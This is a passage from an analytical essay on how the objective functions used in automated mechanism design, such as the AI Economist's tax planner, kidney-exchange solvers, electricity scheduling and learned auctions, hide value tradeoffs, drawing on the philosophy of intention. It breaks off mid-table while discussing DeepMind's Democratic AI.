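*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) shows how many value judgements a short formula can contain. It simulates a small economy on a grid, where four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn between 10 and 30 coins each, depending on the builder's skill. Each worker learns by trial and error to maximise a utility that rises with coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour. The less skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learn to buy materials and build.

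The planner is another neural network. It can see what the workers own and trade but not how skilled they are. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year every worker gets an equal share of the revenue. The planner's objective in one set of experiments was

$$\text{social welfare}=\text{equality}\times\text{productivity}$$

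Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is one minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all.

The product contains an exchange rate between the two goods. Suppose equality falls from 0.50 to 0.45, a fall of 10%. For the score to stay the same, productivity must rise from $P$ to $P'$, where

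$$0.50\,P=0.45\,P'\quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{P'}{P}=\frac{0.50}{0.45}\approx 1.111$$

If the objective is equality multiplied by productivity, a rise of about 11.1% in equality makes up for a 10% loss in productivity. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, compared with no taxes. By this objective, the result is an improvement of about 31%, since 1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31. Someone who gave productivity much more weight could call the same result a failure.

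Under the product of equality and productivity, a gain in equality is worth more when equality is low, whereas under a weighted sum it is worth the same at every level. When output is 1,000 coins, for example, a gain of 0.01 under the product is worth about 50 coins if equality stands at 0.2, 20 coins if it stands at 0.5, and 11 coins if it stands at 0.9. A designer using a weighted sum has to pick the weights. The product also has a weight, though a less obvious one, which is the exponent of one on equality. If the designer squared equality before multiplying, productivity would have to rise by 23.5% to make up for a 10% fall in equality.

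A little algebra reveals a stronger judgement. The Gini index adds up the gaps in coins between every pair of workers and divides by the total number of coins and the number of workers, $N$. When the formula multiplies equality by productivity, the total cancels, and the score becomes the total number of coins minus the sum of the gaps divided by $N-1$. If $C_{(1)}$ stands for the poorest worker's coins and $C_{(N)}$ for the richest worker's, this is the same as

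$$\text{equality}\times\text{productivity}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,C_{(k)}$$

With four workers, the poorest worker's coins count toward the score at a rate of 2, the next worker's at 4/3, the next at 2/3, and the richest worker's at zero. If the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7. If the richest worker has 70 coins instead of 40, the score is still 66.7, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the gain in output. A minister who asked for "a balance between equality and productivity" might be surprised by this. The formula also leaves out labour, so the score would go up if everyone worked twice as hard for one more coin each.

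The planner's other objective does take account of labour. It is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with weights that fall as a worker gets richer. This favours the poor in two ways, because an extra coin adds less utility for a richer worker, and that worker's utility also counts for less in the average. The descriptions of this objective are inconsistent. The 2020 version reserves the word "utilitarian" for equal weights, but the 2022 version applies it to the unequal ones. The 2022 version also describes the weights as the inverse of pretax income, but its later formula uses the coins a worker has accumulated after tax.

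In one simulated layout, the two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers. With ten workers the taxes differed, and the product led to lower rates overall. This is an example of the difficulty Kripke raised. A ministry that had tried both objectives only on the four-worker economy would have had little reason to prefer one, and its approval of the results would not have shown which one matched its goal.

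### A strange tax schedule

According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the planner learned to set taxes above 50% at all income levels and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. They call this a regressive policy that voters would be unlikely to accept, and suggest that the simulated workers may not behave enough like people.

In the original paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues report instead that the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510 coins. They call the schedule neither progressive nor regressive, and say that during training the planner raised the rates in three brackets and kept them low in the others. Low rates in several brackets are hard to reconcile with the review's description of rates above 50% everywhere. The review may be describing a different experiment, since the paper covers six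 versions of the economy with two objectives each, and the taxes vary a good deal among them. In both accounts, some workers on modest incomes faced higher rates than some who earned far more.

Such rates needn't leave the poor worse off. Suppose four people earn 20, 40, 60 and 280 coins, and the tax is 80% on the first 50 coins and 50% on the rest. They pay 16, 32, 45 and 155 coins. The revenue of 248 is split equally, so each gets back 62, and they end up with 66, 70, 77 and 187. The poorest person's income more than triples, even though the tax rate is highest at the bottom. This ignores any change in how much people work. Salesforce AI Research's *The AI Economist*, a blog post about the 2020 experiments, also describes lower earners who faced higher tax rates but came out ahead once the revenue had gone back to the workers. Economists who study optimal taxation often recommend subsidizing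 people with low earnings and withdrawing the subsidy steeply as they earn more, which amounts to a high tax rate near the bottom.

A strange result might mean that the objective function was wrong, but it could also have other causes, such as a faulty search. There is some evidence against that here. In a simpler economy, where each worker makes a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. Repeated runs from different random starts also led to similar schedules.

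Another possible cause is the model of the economy. In the four-worker version, the tax bracket from 204 to 510 coins directly affected only the most skilled builder. But when the rate in that bracket rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. A low rate on high earners therefore helped the poor. That may be true in an economy with one main customer for building materials, but whether it holds for a country is an empirical question.

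If the search and the model are both sound and the principal still objects to the result, it has to decide whether to revise the formula or accept the result. Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan face a similar choice in *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice*, where they note that wide gaps remain between tax theory and actual policy and call it a difficult question whether policymakers should learn from theorists or the other way around. One test is to explain to the ministry why the schedule scores well, including where the revenue goes. If officials then drop their objection, the formula probably did express their goal, and they had only misjudged what that goal required. If they understand the explanation and still object, they want something the formula leaves out, such as a rule against taxing low earners at higher rates. The test is imperfect because hearing the explanation may change what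 they want.

The odd rates are therefore weak evidence against the formula. The zero weight on the richest worker's coins is stronger evidence, because it follows from the formula in any economy. But the zero weight is not clearly a mistake. Many tax theorists think an extra dollar for the very richest adds almost nothing to social welfare, so they might accept it, though a government that believes people have some claim to what they earn would reject it.

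The choice of formula also affects what counts as success. In 2020 Zheng, Trott and colleagues tested one of the learned tax schedules on paid volunteers, who played a version of the game without trading. The AI Economist had been set up to maximise equality times productivity, and on that measure its schedule did about as well as taxes based on Saez's formula. It did significantly better than every alternative on the welfare function that gives extra weight to the poor. Later systems use a language model as the planner. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) have one propose tax schedules for simulated workers based on US census data. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome than Saez's taxes produced, though that result also depends on how one measures a social outcome.

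### When other people write the formula

Public bodies often hire economists to write the formula for them, and then the goal and the objective may come from different people. *The normative gap* (Hitzig 2019) examines the redesign of the system that assigns children to public schools in Boston. Under the old system, families could lose by listing schools in their true order. A child who listed a popular school first and failed to get in might find that the second choice had already filled up with children who had listed it first. The economists' replacement, which the city adopted in 2005, removed this risk.

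Safety of this kind is a formal property that a system can have whether its schools are integrated or segregated. The difference mattered in Boston, where a federal court found in 1974 that the city was deliberately segregating its schools, and arguments about assignment went on for decades. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put into practice an elaborate ideal theory of justice, which describes a just society rather than starting from existing injustices. A "normative gap" then opens between the policymakers' goals and the economic design's objectives. Hitzig warns that this can make it harder for the people affected to criticise a policy on moral grounds and can take political questions out of politics.

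Boston's economists produced this gap between the formal objective and the policy's purpose without an AI system. But a person who designs rules by hand can notice that a rule would defeat that purpose, even if the formal criteria never mention it. An automated search uses only the formula and the constraints, so reviewers have to catch anything those omit.

Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan (2021), in *Design Choices*, make a different criticism. Mechanism design earned its reputation as a way to serve social welfare through people's own choices, and they argue that digital platforms borrow that reputation while using the methods for their own ends. Their examples are advertising auctions and apps that coordinate gig work, which they say firms use to know more than everyone else, shift costs onto others, and steer what people do.

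Hitzig worries that the formula fails to express the principal's goal, but on a platform it may express that goal very accurately. Alibaba sets the weights in the Taobao auction's formula, so advertisers' and shoppers' interests count only as much as the company decides. If the company maximises revenue, the objective is still the principal's, which is what Viljoen and colleagues object to. Their argument is strongest where a firm describes its auction as good for everyone while the weights favour the firm, because the public description then misstates the real goal expressed in the formula.

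Economists answer both criticisms by arguing that a formula at least makes an aim open to dispute. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) accepts that an institution's mission may differ from what academic economists usually pursue, and advises designers to study the institution's history to learn its purpose. It calls an objective legitimate if people can discuss it publicly, and holds that economists are well placed to formalize ethical aims, including those that concern more than outcomes. This argument has some merit. Anyone who knows the AI Economist's formula can ask why a 10% loss of equality should be worth an 11.1% gain in output, whereas nobody can calculate what a minister means by a fair balance.

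How much this helps depends on who can see and understand the formula. Most taxpayers won't do the algebra needed to discover that the richest worker's coins have zero weight, which supports Hitzig's worry about politics. On platforms the obstacle is more basic, because advertisers can't dispute weights that the company doesn't disclose.

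## When several sets of rules satisfy the same objective

Even if the principal is happy with the formula and how it ranks outcomes, more than one set of rules may reach the highest possible score. Take a seller with one item and one possible buyer, who values it at 1 or 2 with equal chance. The seller doesn't know which, and wants the highest average revenue. At a price of 1, the buyer always buys and the seller earns 1. At a price of 2, the buyer buys half the time, so the seller again earns 1 on average.

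At a price of 1, the buyer has an even chance of getting something worth 2, for an expected gain of 0.5, while at a price of 2 the buyer never gains anything. Total welfare, the buyer's expected gain plus the seller's expected revenue, is 1.5 at the lower price and 1 at the higher one.

There are also infinitely many rules in between. For any $q$ from 0 to 1, the seller can offer a ticket that costs $q$ and wins the item with probability $q$, alongside the item itself at a price of $2-q$. A buyer with the low value takes the ticket and breaks even. A buyer with the high value gains $q$ either way, and we can assume this buyer takes the item. Average revenue is

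$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(2-q)=1$$

whatever $q$ is, while the buyer's expected gain is $q/2$. A seller who asks only for the most revenue has left the buyer's gain open, anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

Underdetermination occurs when rules meet the objective and the constraints equally well but differ in ways people care about. The tie in this example exists only because the chances are equal. Real objectives leave the choice of rules open for reasons that depend less on exact numbers.

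### Ties between patients

Many people who need a kidney know someone willing to give them one, but around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with their intended recipient (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025, *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*). Exchange programmes let such patients swap donors. At regular intervals, software selects a set of swaps from the pool of patient-donor pairs, usually to maximise the number of transplants.

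Often several plans achieve the maximum number of transplants. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both. Either swap gives two transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that which patient misses out depends on details of the solver. They tried using people's moral judgements to break such ties instead.

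Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online participants which facts about a patient a kidney policy ought to consider. They used the most popular answers to build eight patient profiles, which combined age, drinking habits and other health problems. A second group of 289 people then chose who should get a single kidney in every pair of profiles. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94.0% of comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score $p$ for each profile, such that profile $i$ beats profile $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The top profile scored 1 and the bottom one 0.003.

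The revised algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the plan with the highest total score among those that reach this number. The scores therefore can never reduce the number of transplants in that round. In simulations covering five years, the original and revised algorithms each matched about 61.7% of pairs. The original matched every profile at roughly that rate, but the revised one matched the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one. Almost all of the change was among the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order gave almost the same results.

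Freedman and colleagues don't recommend these weights for real patients, since paid online volunteers shouldn't set them. But the simulations suggest how much the aim of maximising transplants leaves open. A tie-breaking rule can nearly double one group's chances relative to another's without lowering the total number of transplants.

Another proposal is to draw lots among the best plans. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a school that has three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only come together. The school can fill its places with the twins and any one of the others, or with the three others. At their default settings, two leading commercial solvers always returned the three others, regardless of the order in which the researchers entered the applicants,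 so the twins never got in even though nobody had decided to exclude them. A lottery that picks the three others 40% of the time and each remaining option 20% of the time gives every child a 60% chance of a place.

This is common in kidney exchange. In simulated pools of 70 pairs, Demeulemeester and colleagues found that 29.5 pairs on average appeared in some of the largest plans but not in others. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) used data from an American programme to build pools of 200 pairs. Its lottery, which raises the lowest chances first, gave a one-in-five chance of a match to pairs that the default solver almost always left out. In a simulation of two-way swaps over 25 months, the lottery matched the same number of people to within a fraction of a person, and the 90th percentile of waiting times fell from 11.1 months to 10.4.

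Shuffling the input before running an ordinary solver is a remedy that takes less computation, but the two studies differ on how well it works. Chang and colleagues found that its results came close to those of their lottery. In almost all of the 70-pair pools that Demeulemeester and colleagues tested, shuffling left the unluckiest patient with less than 5% of the chance that the best lottery would have given. The difference may arise because Chang and colleagues compared the whole spread of chances, not just the lowest one.

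Drawing lots is probably fairer than relying on a solver's defaults, but a lottery also needs its own objective. In another of Demeulemeester and colleagues' examples, three selections tie: Ann alone, Ben with Carol, or Ben with Dan (names added here). No lottery gives all four the same chance, because Ben's chance is always the sum of Carol's and Dan's. Maximising the lowest chance means picking each selection a third of the time, so Ann's chance is 1/3. Maximising the product of the four chances, another standard measure of fairness, gives Ann only 1/4, Ben 3/4, and Carol and Dan 3/8 each. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) describes a different choice, between requiring a minimum number of transplants for patients whose immune systems reject most donors and giving all patients similar chances.

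### Electricity schedules that nearly tie

In many wholesale electricity markets, a system operator collects offers from power plants and decides which will run in each hour of the next day. The objective is to meet demand at the lowest cost. Because plants have start-up costs and minimum outputs, the operator has a vast number of combinations to consider and only a few hours to do it, so it stops at a schedule provably close to the cheapest. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) gives typical margins of 0.1% or 0.001% and describes the choice among schedules within those margins as "random".

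The choice affects what the plants' owners earn. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren used offers from 276 generating units in New England. They varied one setting of an older algorithm to produce eleven schedules, all within 1.82% of the least cost. A unit's surplus is its revenue minus the costs stated in its offer. In each of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than under the cheapest schedule. One unit lost $18,499 under the cheapest schedule but made an average of $152 across the eleven.

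A newer algorithm came much closer to the least cost. Its first schedule cost only 398 dollars more than the cheapest, out of about 8.07 million, but nearly doubled the price of electricity in one hour, from 59.72 to 114.95 dollars per megawatt-hour. The five schedules the algorithm found before the cheapest one all treated two units with identical offers differently, although the cheapest schedule treated them alike.

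Searching for longer does not necessarily bring surpluses closer to their final values. When Sioshansi and colleagues ran a fuller model of the market, the algorithm passed through 38 schedules before it reached the best one. Under the seventeenth schedule, surpluses differed from their final values by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour. The next four schedules were closer to the optimum, but their surpluses were off by 17 to 20 cents. These figures already include the payments that operators make to top up any unit running at a loss.

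O'Neill later co-wrote a reply with Eldridge and Hobbs, *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, which argues that the trouble comes largely from how operators set prices. Under the standard method, the operator fixes the schedule and then derives the price from the units that are running, so the price can change with the schedule. The operator could instead take the price from an easier problem in which units may be partly switched on. The price then wouldn't depend on which schedule the solver happened to find.

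Their example has three types of generator, with five of each, and demand slightly above 225 megawatt-hours.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Output of each generator | Profit at a price of $25 | Profit at a price of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | anything up to 25 | $375 | $125 |
| $15 | exactly 25, or nothing | $250 if it runs, $0 if not | $0 either way |
| $25 | anything up to 25 | $0 | $0 |

The cheapest schedules run all five of the 10-dollar generators, four of the 15-dollar ones, and one 25-dollar generator to meet the last bit of demand. Any one of the five 15-dollar generators can stay off, so five schedules tie. The standard method sets the price at 25 dollars, so the 15-dollar generator that stays off forgoes 250 dollars. It forgoes nothing under the alternative method, which sets the price at 15 dollars.

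Eldridge and colleagues also prove a general limit. If prices come from a relaxed problem of this kind, then replacing the best schedule with the one chosen changes the incomes of generators and consumers, added up without regard to sign, by at most

$$2\,(z_s-z_{LB})+4\,(z_s-z_m)$$

Here $z_s$ is the cost of the chosen schedule, $z_{LB}$ is a proven lower bound on the cost of any schedule, and $z_m$ is the cost of the relaxed problem. In tests modelled on PJM, a large American market, the average change was 0.80% of total cost under standard pricing and 0.01% under the tightest relaxation. In a smaller test system, the corresponding figures were 10.1% and 0.12%.

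This largely answers the complaint about arbitrary schedules, but the objective of lowest cost doesn't determine the pricing method. In the example, lowering the price from 25 dollars to 15 transfers 2,250 dollars from generators to consumers without changing the schedule or its cost. The two methods meet the objective equally well only if generators don't react to them. Under the standard method, owners have a reason to commit their units in advance to secure the profit, and Eldridge and colleagues calculate that this would raise the expected cost by 1.4%. A better model of how participants behave can therefore show which of two apparently equivalent rules meets the objective better.

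### From outcomes to rules

In kidney exchange and electricity scheduling, the solver decides which patients receive kidneys or which generators run, under fixed rules and a fixed instruction to maximise transplants or minimise cost. A rule search picks the rules themselves. The same reasoning applies because the search also maximises a score subject to constraints, with a complete set of allocation and payment rules as each candidate. If several candidates reach the maximum, the search returns one of them, and something other than the objective decides which. The solver that always gave the divorcing couple's painting to the husband was already breaking a tie between rules.

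Rules can also tie because the objective is an average. A price of 1 earns more than a price of 2 from a buyer with the low value and less from a buyer with the high value, and the differences cancel. Ties between rules have longer-lasting effects, too. A patient who loses a tie this month may win one next month, but the choice between tied rules affects everyone who uses the mechanism until somebody changes the rules.

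When values vary continuously, exact ties are less common but near-ties are everywhere. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A price of $p$ then earns

$$p\,(1-p)=\tfrac14-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

on average, and the buyer's expected gain is $(1-p)^2/2$. The best price is 0.5, but prices of 0.45 and 0.55 both earn 0.2475, only 1% less than the maximum. The buyer's expected gain is 0.151 at the lower price and 0.101 at the higher one, a difference of about half. Near a smooth peak, a small change in the rules has very little effect on the score, but it can have a much larger effect on anything the score leaves out. A search that stops within 1% of the best revenue could return either price.

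### Honesty as a penalty

Designers can also make an objective restrict the rules less by turning a constraint into part of the score. RegretNet, a neural network for designing auctions, does this with honesty. *Machine Learning for Optimal Economic Design* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes its two parts. One network takes in the bids and outputs each bidder's chance of getting each item. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of what the allocation is worth according to their bid. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than the allocation is worth to them.

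Honesty depends instead on the penalty for regret. Averaged over types, bidder $i$'s regret is

$$\text{rgt}_i=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{v_i'}\,u_i(v_i',v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i})\Big]$$

where $v_i'$ is any report $i$ might make, and $u_i$ is the value $i$ gets minus the price, given $i$'s true type and everyone's reports. Because regret only lowers the score, the search can give up some honesty to gain some revenue.

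The single buyer who values the item at 1 or 2 shows how this works. Let a buyer who reports 1 pay 1, and a buyer who reports 2 pay $1+t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. If everyone reports honestly, average revenue is $1+t/2$. But the buyer with the high value could save $t$ by reporting 1, so average regret is $r=t/2$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the score is

$$1+r-\lambda r=1+(1-\lambda)\,r$$

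If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best rule in this family charges the buyer the full value they report. It would earn 1.5 if the buyer reported truthfully, which is more than any honest mechanism can earn. But the buyer would always report 1, so the seller would earn 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the search selects the honest rule, and if $\lambda$ is exactly 1, all the rules in the family tie.

A penalty on the square of regret never fully removes it. If the penalty is $\rho r^2/2$ with $\rho \geq 2$, the score is highest at $r=1/\rho$, so a weight of 100 leaves a regret of 0.01. RegretNet combines linear and quadratic penalties and raises the linear weight while regret persists, which is why average regret ends up near zero. But the result depends on the initial weights, how fast they rise, and when training stops. A principal who simply asked for an honest auction hasn't said how much dishonesty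 to tolerate for an extra dollar.

A low average can also hide large gains for a few bidders. An auction in which every bidder could gain 0.01 by lying would get the same score as one with the same revenue in which one bidder in a thousand could gain 10. Dütting and colleagues partly share this concern, and suggest adding other properties that hold in every auction where no bidder can gain by lying, which would rule out some of the bad cases.

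### Cases missing from the data

A search that learns from records can return rules that behave well on those records and unpredictably elsewhere. Suppose a shop's customers have always wanted one or two units of a product. One price list charges 5 per unit. Another charges 5 for one unit, 10 for two, and 30 for three. On the shop's records, it earns the same amount under either list, and neither gives anyone a reason to lie, because customers choose from the list. The first customer who wants three units will pay either 15 or 30, depending on which list the search returned.

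Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites D'Amour and colleagues' 2022 paper for the point that training data need not specify a unique solution. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) states that models with similar validation scores can differ substantially on new kinds of data, and that significant differences can arise even between copies of one model trained from different random seeds.

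An obvious check is to repeat the search from several seeds and compare the results. Repeated runs of the AI Economist produced similar tax schedules, which is some evidence that its objective left little choice of schedule, but the search might also have the same bias every time, as the solvers did with the twins. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) presents a method that looks for models unlike those already found. On a breast-cancer dataset, it produced three high-performing models, and the genes that mattered most in them were entirely different from those that mattered in ten ordinary runs. The paper suggests that underspecification could be measured by how quickly performance drops as the method looks for more alternatives. A designer could try the same with auctions, by searching for one that earns as much as the last but differs from it as much as possible in how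 it treats bidders.

These results concern prediction, and learned mechanisms may not vary as much. Still, one reason to expect new cases is that a new auction may attract bidders or bids that differ from those in the records.

People who know what to expect in unfamiliar cases can narrow the choice. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines the use of clinicians' expectations to guide a model of prostate-cancer risk. The shopkeeper could similarly require that the price per unit never rise with the quantity, which would rule out the second list without data on customers who want three.

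### Does a tie show that the principal didn't care?

One could reply that the objective is still the principal's, because the principal chose a formula that gives the tied rules the same score and must therefore be indifferent between them. Demeulemeester and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker has already put every relevant consideration into the formula, so the tied solutions are equally desirable to it.

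Sometimes it doesn't matter which of the tied options is chosen. Identical generators create exact ties that even commercial solvers can't fully avoid, but NREL, a US government energy laboratory, notes that such generators are usually on the same site and belong to the same company. Probably no one minds which of them runs.

The history of kidney exchange suggests that principals are less often indifferent to a tie when it is between people. Barkel and colleagues report that many national programmes rank several goals. Spain's programme first maximises the number of transplants. Among the plans that achieve this maximum, the software selects those with the most separate exchanges, which keeps each exchange short. It then maximises the number of links that would allow a substitute exchange if someone fell ill, and finally a weighted total. Officials who were indifferent between all the largest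 plans would not have needed the other three criteria.

A principal may also not know there is a tie, because a solver normally returns one answer and doesn't list the others. Near-ties are even weaker evidence of indifference. An electricity operator that accepts a schedule 0.1% above the least cost would prefer a cheaper one, but accepts this one because it is short of time. We can't infer from the margin whether the operator cares which generators get paid.

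A principal who is indifferent between the outcomes may still care how the choice is made. For example, a school might not mind whether it admits the twins or the other three children, but still object to a procedure that could never admit the twins.

The principal can find out how much its objective leaves open. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe how to calculate the most and the least that each participant could receive while the objective stays at its best value. For the buyer in the first example, these are 0.5 and 0. The principal can then ask whether it would give up any revenue to move the buyer from 0 to 0.5. A public body selling surplus equipment might gladly accept 0.99 instead of 1 to do so, in which case it was never indifferent, and its formula left out something it cared about. A private seller might be unwilling to give up anything. For that seller the objection succeeds,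 and either price fully serves the seller's goal. But whoever ought to break the tie, the buyer's loss at a price of 2 has no purpose, because the seller would have earned just as much without it.

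## When the objective fixes the rules but nobody foresaw the tradeoff

A small change in the odds breaks the tie between the two prices. Suppose the buyer values the item at 2 with probability 0.51 and at 1 otherwise. At a price of 1, the seller still earns 1 and the buyer gains 0.51 on average. At a price of 2, the seller now earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average and the buyer still gains nothing.

No other rule earns as much. The lottery tickets that made no difference to revenue in the tie now lower it. With a ticket that wins with probability $q$, average revenue is

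$$0.49\,q+0.51\,(2-q)=1.02-0.02\,q$$

which is highest when $q$ is zero. Any search that works properly will return a price of 2, whatever its random seed. The buyer's loss, which served no purpose in the tie, now earns the seller 0.02.

The seller may never have considered whether gaining 0.02 is worth what the buyer loses. Raising the price takes 0.51 from the buyer on average, 25.5 times what the seller gains. The other 0.49 goes to no one, because in 49% of cases the item stays unsold although the buyer would have paid 1 for it. Total welfare therefore falls from 1.51 to 1.02. A seller who is told only that revenue has gone up by 2% has never seen the value tradeoff in the rules it is using.

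### Wanting the maximum and wanting the winner

A short argument suggests that the seller chose this tradeoff anyway:

1. The principal intends whatever rules maximise its objective.
2. These rules maximise it.
3. So the principal intends these rules, including the tradeoff they contain.

People intend things under some descriptions and not others. Suppose a town council resolves to buy road salt from whichever firm offers the lowest price, and that firm turns out to belong to the mayor's brother. The council intended to buy from the lowest bidder, but it didn't intend to buy from the mayor's brother, and it may be appalled to find out that it did.

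*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known example with the same structure. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues give a formal definition of intention consistent with this judgment, and prove that under it an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A seller who has only asked for the most revenue has a model that includes the search and the revenue, but not a price of 2 or a buyer who gains nothing.

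The general intention still matters. The council can't accuse its purchasing officer of disobedience, and the seller can't complain that the search departed from the stated objective. The price of 2 is there to raise revenue, as the seller asked. So the rules can get their purpose from the principal and still contain a tradeoff the principal never chose.

How much the general intention covers depends on what the principal had already settled. One seller may have thought about buyers and decided to maximise revenue however much they lose. That seller has accepted in advance any tradeoff between revenue and buyers' losses, so the argument's conclusion is close to the truth. Another seller may not have considered buyers' losses. Rozeboom (2015) observes in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that someone who discovers a serious drawback only after deciding may reasonably become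 unsettled about what to do. If the figure of 25.5 would make the seller reconsider, the original decision to maximise revenue didn't cover it.

### Intended and foreseen effects

Suppose the seller does learn everything about the price of 2 and posts that price. The seller now intends to charge 2. It is less clear that the seller intends the effect on the buyer, because people don't generally intend everything they expect to cause.

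The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) is the usual source for this point. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he compares two pilots in the same war. Terror Bomber kills children to terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing the explosion will kill children nearby. Both expect the deaths, but only Terror Bomber uses them as a means to victory. For Strategic Bomber they are a side effect, even though he took them seriously when he decided.

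The distinction matters morally under the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result when it would forbid the same harm as a means to that result. Strategic Bomber foresaw the deaths, so a principal who never looked at the tradeoff is one step further from intending it.

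Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three features of intention that Bratman identified. Someone who intends an outcome has to work out how to achieve it, can't rationally keep the intention while choosing an option that rules it out, and will usually try to bring it about. The seller's attitude to the buyer's final position has none of these features. If the seller could give the buyer an extra worth 0.51 to the buyer at no cost to itself, it would have no reason to refuse.

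But the seller does try to get the buyer's money. When the item is worth 2 to the buyer, raising the price moves one coin from the buyer to the seller, and the seller raises the price to get that coin. It would be odd for the seller to say that it intended to gain the coin but didn't intend the buyer to lose it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms seem too close to the intended means to count as side effects.

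Ward and colleagues' definition makes the difficulty more precise. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action, once guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be at least as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would start the fire even if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

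The same test can be applied to the price of 2, with a price of 1 as the alternative:

| Outcome guaranteed at a price of 1 | What the seller would then earn | Does the seller intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with the high value pays 2 | 1.51 | Yes |
| The buyer ends up with no gain, for reasons that don't affect sales | 1 | No |
| The item stays unsold when the buyer has the low value | 0.51 | No |

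The seller intends an outcome only if the figure in the middle column is at least 1.02. By this test the waste is a side effect, which seems right. For the buyer, the result depends on how the outcome is described. The seller intends the buyer to pay the second coin but does not intend the buyer to end up with no gain, although for a buyer with the high value these are the same event. The definition helps identify which parts of a tradeoff serve the objective, but it doesn't solve the problem of closeness.

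It also leaves out Peet's view that intentions can be comparisons between options, which matters for tradeoffs. In Peet's example, a billionaire offers a man named Ben three million dollars to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside, and reluctantly carries on. Peet argues that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live.

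A value tradeoff is also a comparison. A seller who has seen both prices and picks 2 intends to take the buyer's whole gain rather than give up 0.02, even if it wishes the buyer no harm. This doesn't depend on Peet's theory, since Bratman and Rozeboom both hold that a clear-headed person who has considered an option's side effects chooses them along with the option. But this applies only if the seller has compared the prices. The search compared them by revenue alone, and if nobody else compared them, nobody has decided that an extra 0.02 in revenue was worth the buyer's loss of 0.51.

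### Rules that win votes

The tradeoff is easy to work out with one buyer and two prices, but it was very hard to predict in Democratic AI, a DeepMind project. The researchers designed the search to find rules that people would vote for, without specifying what a fair distribution was.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an investment game for four players. At the start of each round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three receive identical amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism divides it among the players. If the mechanism always divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, although all four would do better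 if everyone contributed.

The researchers compared their learned rule with three standard schemes. Suppose the player with 10 coins contributes 5, and three players with 2 coins each contribute all they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which the schemes divide as follows.

| Scheme | Each player's share depends on | Returned to the player with 10 coins | Returned to each player with 2 coins |
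|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | nothing (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

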